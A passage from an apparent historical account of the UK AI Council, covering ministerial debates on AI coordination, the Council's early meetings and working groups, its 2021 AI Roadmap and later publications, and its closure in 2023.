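Another part of Whitehall, the Government Digital Service in the Cabinet Office, was responsible for the government's own use of AI. BEIS was one of the Council's two sponsors. Its science minister, Amanda Solloway, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee in October 2020 that she had asked for a grid of responsibilities because she "was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally".

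Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister at DCMS, thought that spreading responsibility for AI across departments was a strength. She argued that if one minister were responsible, other departments might lose interest. She had seen shared responsibility work as a health minister, when seven ministers from seven departments signed a strategy for carers. Lord Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister he had yet heard. It is a fair argument for involving every department, but it does not settle who decides when they disagree.

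On 18 December 2020 the Liaison Committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, a follow-up to the 2018 report of the Lords committee on AI. Clement-Jones praised the government for setting up a range of advisory bodies but said there must be "more and better coordination, and it must start at the top", according to WiredGov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020). The Liaison Committee wanted a Cabinet committee on AI, which would first commission a five-year strategy that considered whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient. The Liaison Committee also wanted the Council to identify the industries whose workers were most at risk from AI, and the skills they lacked.

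Ministers replied two months later in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They presented the existing split between DCMS, BEIS and the Cabinet Office as an advantage. They did not agree to a Cabinet committee, but said that if they decided to write a national AI strategy, it would look at governance up to that level. They cited an official estimate that 7.5% of jobs were at high risk of automation and listed their training schemes, but did not ask the Council to find out which industries were most exposed. The peers had also wanted the data protection regulator to have a training course ready for other regulators by July 2021. Ministers passed that idea to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations.

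The law firm Slaughter and May titled its commentary on the reply *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee’s recommendations regarding AI strategy*. But the government launched a national AI strategy later in 2021. Both the peers and the Council, in its *AI Roadmap*, had recommended one, so it is hard to tell whose advice ministers had taken.

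## The first three meetings and the working groups, September 2019 to March 2020

The Council first met on 9 September 2019 at Church House in Westminster, more than a year after the date ministers had set. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2019), 16 of the 22 members attended, along with ten officials and one minister, Matt Warman, who was responsible for digital and broadband policy at DCMS. No BEIS minister attended.

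Goldstaub told the members that she wanted the Council to help with national problems such as climate change and inequality. Officials described the history of the Office for AI, and members then approved two papers they had received in advance, the "Framework" and the "Ways of Working".

### Three themes and one sector

Members agreed to concentrate on data, skills, and "narrative and perception", meaning how people talk and think about AI. Each member had discussed possible themes in individual meetings over the summer, and someone had combined their suggestions into these three. The minutes do not record who did this, but that person had considerable influence, since the Council adopted all three themes.

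At the government's urging, the Council also made health the "unifying aim" of the three themes. The data group might, for example, have looked at how hospitals share scans, and the skills group at training for nurses. Members noted that others were already doing good work on health, and thought the Council could learn from good and bad examples of how the sector managed its data. The aim could change if the government wanted a different one or the Council advised a change.

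Each theme had a working group. Neil Lawrence and Martin Tisné led the data group, and Hall led the skills group. The Council put off choosing a lead for the narrative group, and the minutes of the next two meetings do not name one.

On data, members wanted start-ups and universities to have easier access to government datasets, and thought data trusts were worth developing further. On skills, they discussed attracting people from abroad, which might mean reviewing visa rules, and training more people in the UK. They also asked how government and industry should help people left behind by the technology.

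The discussion of narratives was less settled. Members wanted to move public conversation "away from the extremes". Their ideas included positive news stories and a clearer account of what AI can and cannot yet do. These could easily conflict, because an honest account of AI's limits may lower people's confidence in it.

Members also discussed how to support the government's work while feeling able to offer "independent, bold ideas". The meeting was a compromise between the two, since the members supplied the themes and the government supplied the priority sector.

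### The December workshop

The second meeting, on 5 December 2019, fell a week before a general election. In the weeks before an election, British civil servants avoid activity that could affect the campaign or seem to favour a party. The Council therefore held an informal workshop for 13 members, with no minister present and officials in "listening mode only", according to the minutes of the AI Council (2019). Officials explained the restrictions, took notes, and ended the session with a summary and "additional considerations" for the working groups. The secretariat could not formally rejoin the groups' work until January.

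In October the Council had invited anyone interested to contribute to the working groups. Goldstaub reported that more than 500 people and organisations had responded. The Council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, puts the number at more than 450 people, possibly because it leaves out organisations. The leads had hundreds of volunteers to organise and little time for Council work.

The data group planned to identify what hinders organisations that want or need to share data. It would review earlier projects that had asked the public about data, sort the volunteers by field, and use their answers to make a "heatmap" of barriers. Although the Council had made health the unifying aim three months earlier, health was now one of several fields, alongside the environment and national security.

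The skills group, which had added "diversity" to its name, discussed online courses, professional development and training for teachers. It also considered whether the apprenticeship levy, a charge on large employers that pays for training, could fund AI skills. It planned to set up subgroups for its priorities and find volunteers for each.

The narratives group accepted that most stories about AI already existed and that some were heard more than others. It thought that who told a story mattered as much as the story itself. A warning about facial recognition, for example, may carry more weight from a police chief than from a software company's competitor. The group planned to collect and classify the stories and work out who was telling them, because without a baseline nobody could tell whether public perceptions had changed.

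### March 2020

The third meeting was on 9 March 2020, two weeks before the first national lockdown. Goldstaub had told members in December that it would be held outside London, but the Council returned to Church House, and the minutes of the AI Council (2020) give no reason. Fifteen members attended, and Goldstaub apologised for others who had been called into emergency meetings at the last minute. For the first time, both sponsoring departments sent a minister: Caroline Dinenage from DCMS and Amanda Solloway from BEIS.

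The data group had surveyed its volunteers for real examples of data sharing, working with the Open Data Institute and the DCMS team writing the National Data Strategy. The responses "largely reflected existing research", perhaps predictably, since people who volunteer for a data-sharing group are likely to know the research already. The group decided to send the survey to a wider audience and to draw on the experience of other industries' councils. It would then match the successes and failures to different ways of managing shared data.

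The skills group had chosen diversity for its first project and planned to ask people working on AI skills for their experience and suggestions before deciding what to do. The narratives group was still refining a survey that it planned to send to all the Council's volunteers, and the BBC had offered to sort the answers. Six months after the first meeting, all three groups were still gathering information, which was slow but not surprising for part-time volunteers who had lost several weeks to an election.

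Members also discussed the country's overall approach to AI, starting from a paper by officials. They wanted a strong government vision, with "appropriate funding" and departments working towards the same ends. They wanted more investment in skills and a renewed focus on infrastructure and research. They considered whether to favour particular industries and regions. At the end of the meeting, they agreed to look for ways to present their priorities jointly to the government.

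The minutes of the three meetings contain no report from the Office for AI on the delivery of the AI Sector Deal, although ministers had promised in 2018 that the Office would report on it to the Council regularly. The closest item was the September presentation on the Office's history and "the work of the AI review".

### Who came

On average, two-thirds of the members attended each of the first three meetings. Nine came to all three, including the chair, Goldstaub, and the known group leads, Hall, Lawrence and Tisné. Chris Bishop of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who had moved to Google by March, missed all three.

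Only two of the seven members from companies, Ann Cairns of Mastercard and Paul Clarke of Ocado, took part in the December workshop, so the groups' first plans came mostly from academics and people in public or non-profit bodies. Companies selling AI are therefore less likely to have dominated the early work, but the government also heard less from the largest AI developers than one would expect from the membership list.

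### What the minutes can show

The minutes are good evidence of who attended, what they discussed and what they decided, but much poorer evidence of disagreement, because they summarise views without naming who held them. Typical phrases are "members felt" and "there was agreement among members". If someone had argued that health was the wrong priority, or that the Council should not promote good news about AI, a reader today would probably not know. The Office for AI, as secretariat, also wrote the summaries.

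The Council's influence is even harder to see. The terms of reference required a department to respond to a Council recommendation at the next meeting, but the minutes of the first three meetings record no formal recommendation to a department and no reply. In December 2020 Goldstaub told members that the forthcoming *AI Roadmap* "was already influencing Government policy making", according to the minutes of the AI Council (2020), which give no example. It is more useful to trace one idea, such as the wish for a government vision, through later documents.

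### From a wish to the AI Roadmap

At the end of March 2020 the Council paused all three working groups because of the pandemic, as the AI Council's *Covid-19* (2020) explains. The Council met weekly instead, then every two weeks from May, to discuss how people working in AI could help and what start-ups needed to survive. It returned to quarterly meetings in June and intended to restart the groups when it could.

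On 11 June members met online to discuss the government's research strategy, a parliamentary inquiry into a proposed new research funding agency, and the economic recovery. In March they had wanted the government to provide a vision, but in each of these discussions they concluded that the Council should write its own. By the third discussion they had added a "Roadmap" to set out what the vision would require, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2020).

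Officials at the June meeting commented on how the government might receive a roadmap, and mentioned its priorities of jobs, growth and "levelling up", the policy of raising prosperity outside London and the South East. The published *AI Roadmap* refers to levelling up several times. This may reflect the officials' influence, or the members may already have known what would appeal to the government. In September members discussed in small groups how to make the roadmap most effective, including whether to focus on areas with less government support, according to the AI Council's minutes (2020).

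The Council published the *AI Roadmap* on 6 January 2021, after more than 50 meetings with people working in AI. In the AI Council's *Executive summary* (2021), it said that the document reflected its own views and those of more than 100 other experts. The 16 recommendations fall under four headings:

- **Research, development and innovation (1–3):** sustained public investment, long-term funding and a wider regional presence for the Alan Turing Institute, and ambitious "moonshot" projects that use and advance AI.
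- **Skills and diversity (4–6):** a ten-year programme of advanced training, close tracking of diversity, and a basic understanding of AI and data for everyone.
- **Data, infrastructure and public trust (7–10):** better access to data, standards for governing it, public scrutiny of automated decisions, and a considered position towards other leading AI countries.
- **National, cross-sector adoption (11–16):** help for businesses that buy AI, start-ups that sell it and public bodies that use it, and work on climate change, security and healthcare.

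The Council most wanted a national AI strategy that would increase investment for a decade and beyond, close to what members had asked for in March 2020. It also thought demand would justify five to ten times as many training places as the Hall–Pesenti review had proposed.

The AI Council's text clearly reflects the working groups' subjects. It called for guidelines on legal structures for sharing data and an online academy to teach people about AI throughout their lives. The last of its 16 recommendations was about health, which had been intended to unite the groups.

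The Council's approach to public perception changed most. In September 2019 members talked about positive news stories, but in the *AI Roadmap* the Council preferred a lasting source of trustworthy information to "a single educational or promotional campaign". It also suggested a Public Interest Data Bill to cover transparency about automated decisions, the public's right to give meaningful input, and enforceable sanctions. The bill was a more serious answer to distrust because it would give people some means of acting on their objections.

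Some recommendations would have benefited members' own organisations. For example, the Council wanted assured long-term funding for the Alan Turing Institute, which its member Adrian Smith ran. But it also criticised the institute's original membership model for "inadvertently excluding excellent research teams".

In February 2021 the UK government told the House of Lords that it was considering the recommendations and working with the Council to "embed" them. The national AI strategy followed later that year.

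### The later publications

In March 2021 the Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship*. It compares three ways of managing shared data. In a data trust, people hand their rights over their data to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act for them under court supervision. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and control it together. In the third approach, organisations share data through contracts or a company set up for the purpose, perhaps with an independent steward. Cooperatives and contracts were already in use, but data trusts in this strict sense still needed pilots. Hall explained in the foreword that she and Pesenti had used "data trust" more broadly in 2017, to mean any institution that lets organisations share data in a trustworthy way.

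The government credited this project to the Council's data working group, but Hall wrote that she had planned it in 2019 with John Taysom, co-founder of the data privacy company Privitar, and Michael Hatchard, a retired lawyer. She wrote that they had convened a separate group of experts, which first met that December. The Council's minutes of September 2020 support her account, since they describe a group with "a handful of Council members" and the Ada Lovelace Institute as its secretariat. They also record that members were invited to consider whether the Council could endorse the report.

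In June 2021, the Alan Turing Institute, working with the Council, surveyed people who research, develop or use AI. The survey was meant to inform the national strategy, and its questions followed the four headings of the *AI Roadmap*, according to the OECD's entry for the *AI Ecosystem Survey Summary Report* (2025). These two publications and the *AI Roadmap* are the only reports on the government's *AI Council* page, which does not include the collection of AI narratives.

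### The end of the Council

The Council last met on 21 June 2023, with 16 members present, the same number as at its first meeting. The government said in its notice *AI Council* that it was ending the Council because members' terms were coming to an end and DSIT was setting up a wider group of advisers on technology, including AI. At the meeting, a DSIT official called the new arrangement "more flexible" (AI Council minutes, 2023). The end of the terms explains why the members left, but ministers could have appointed others.
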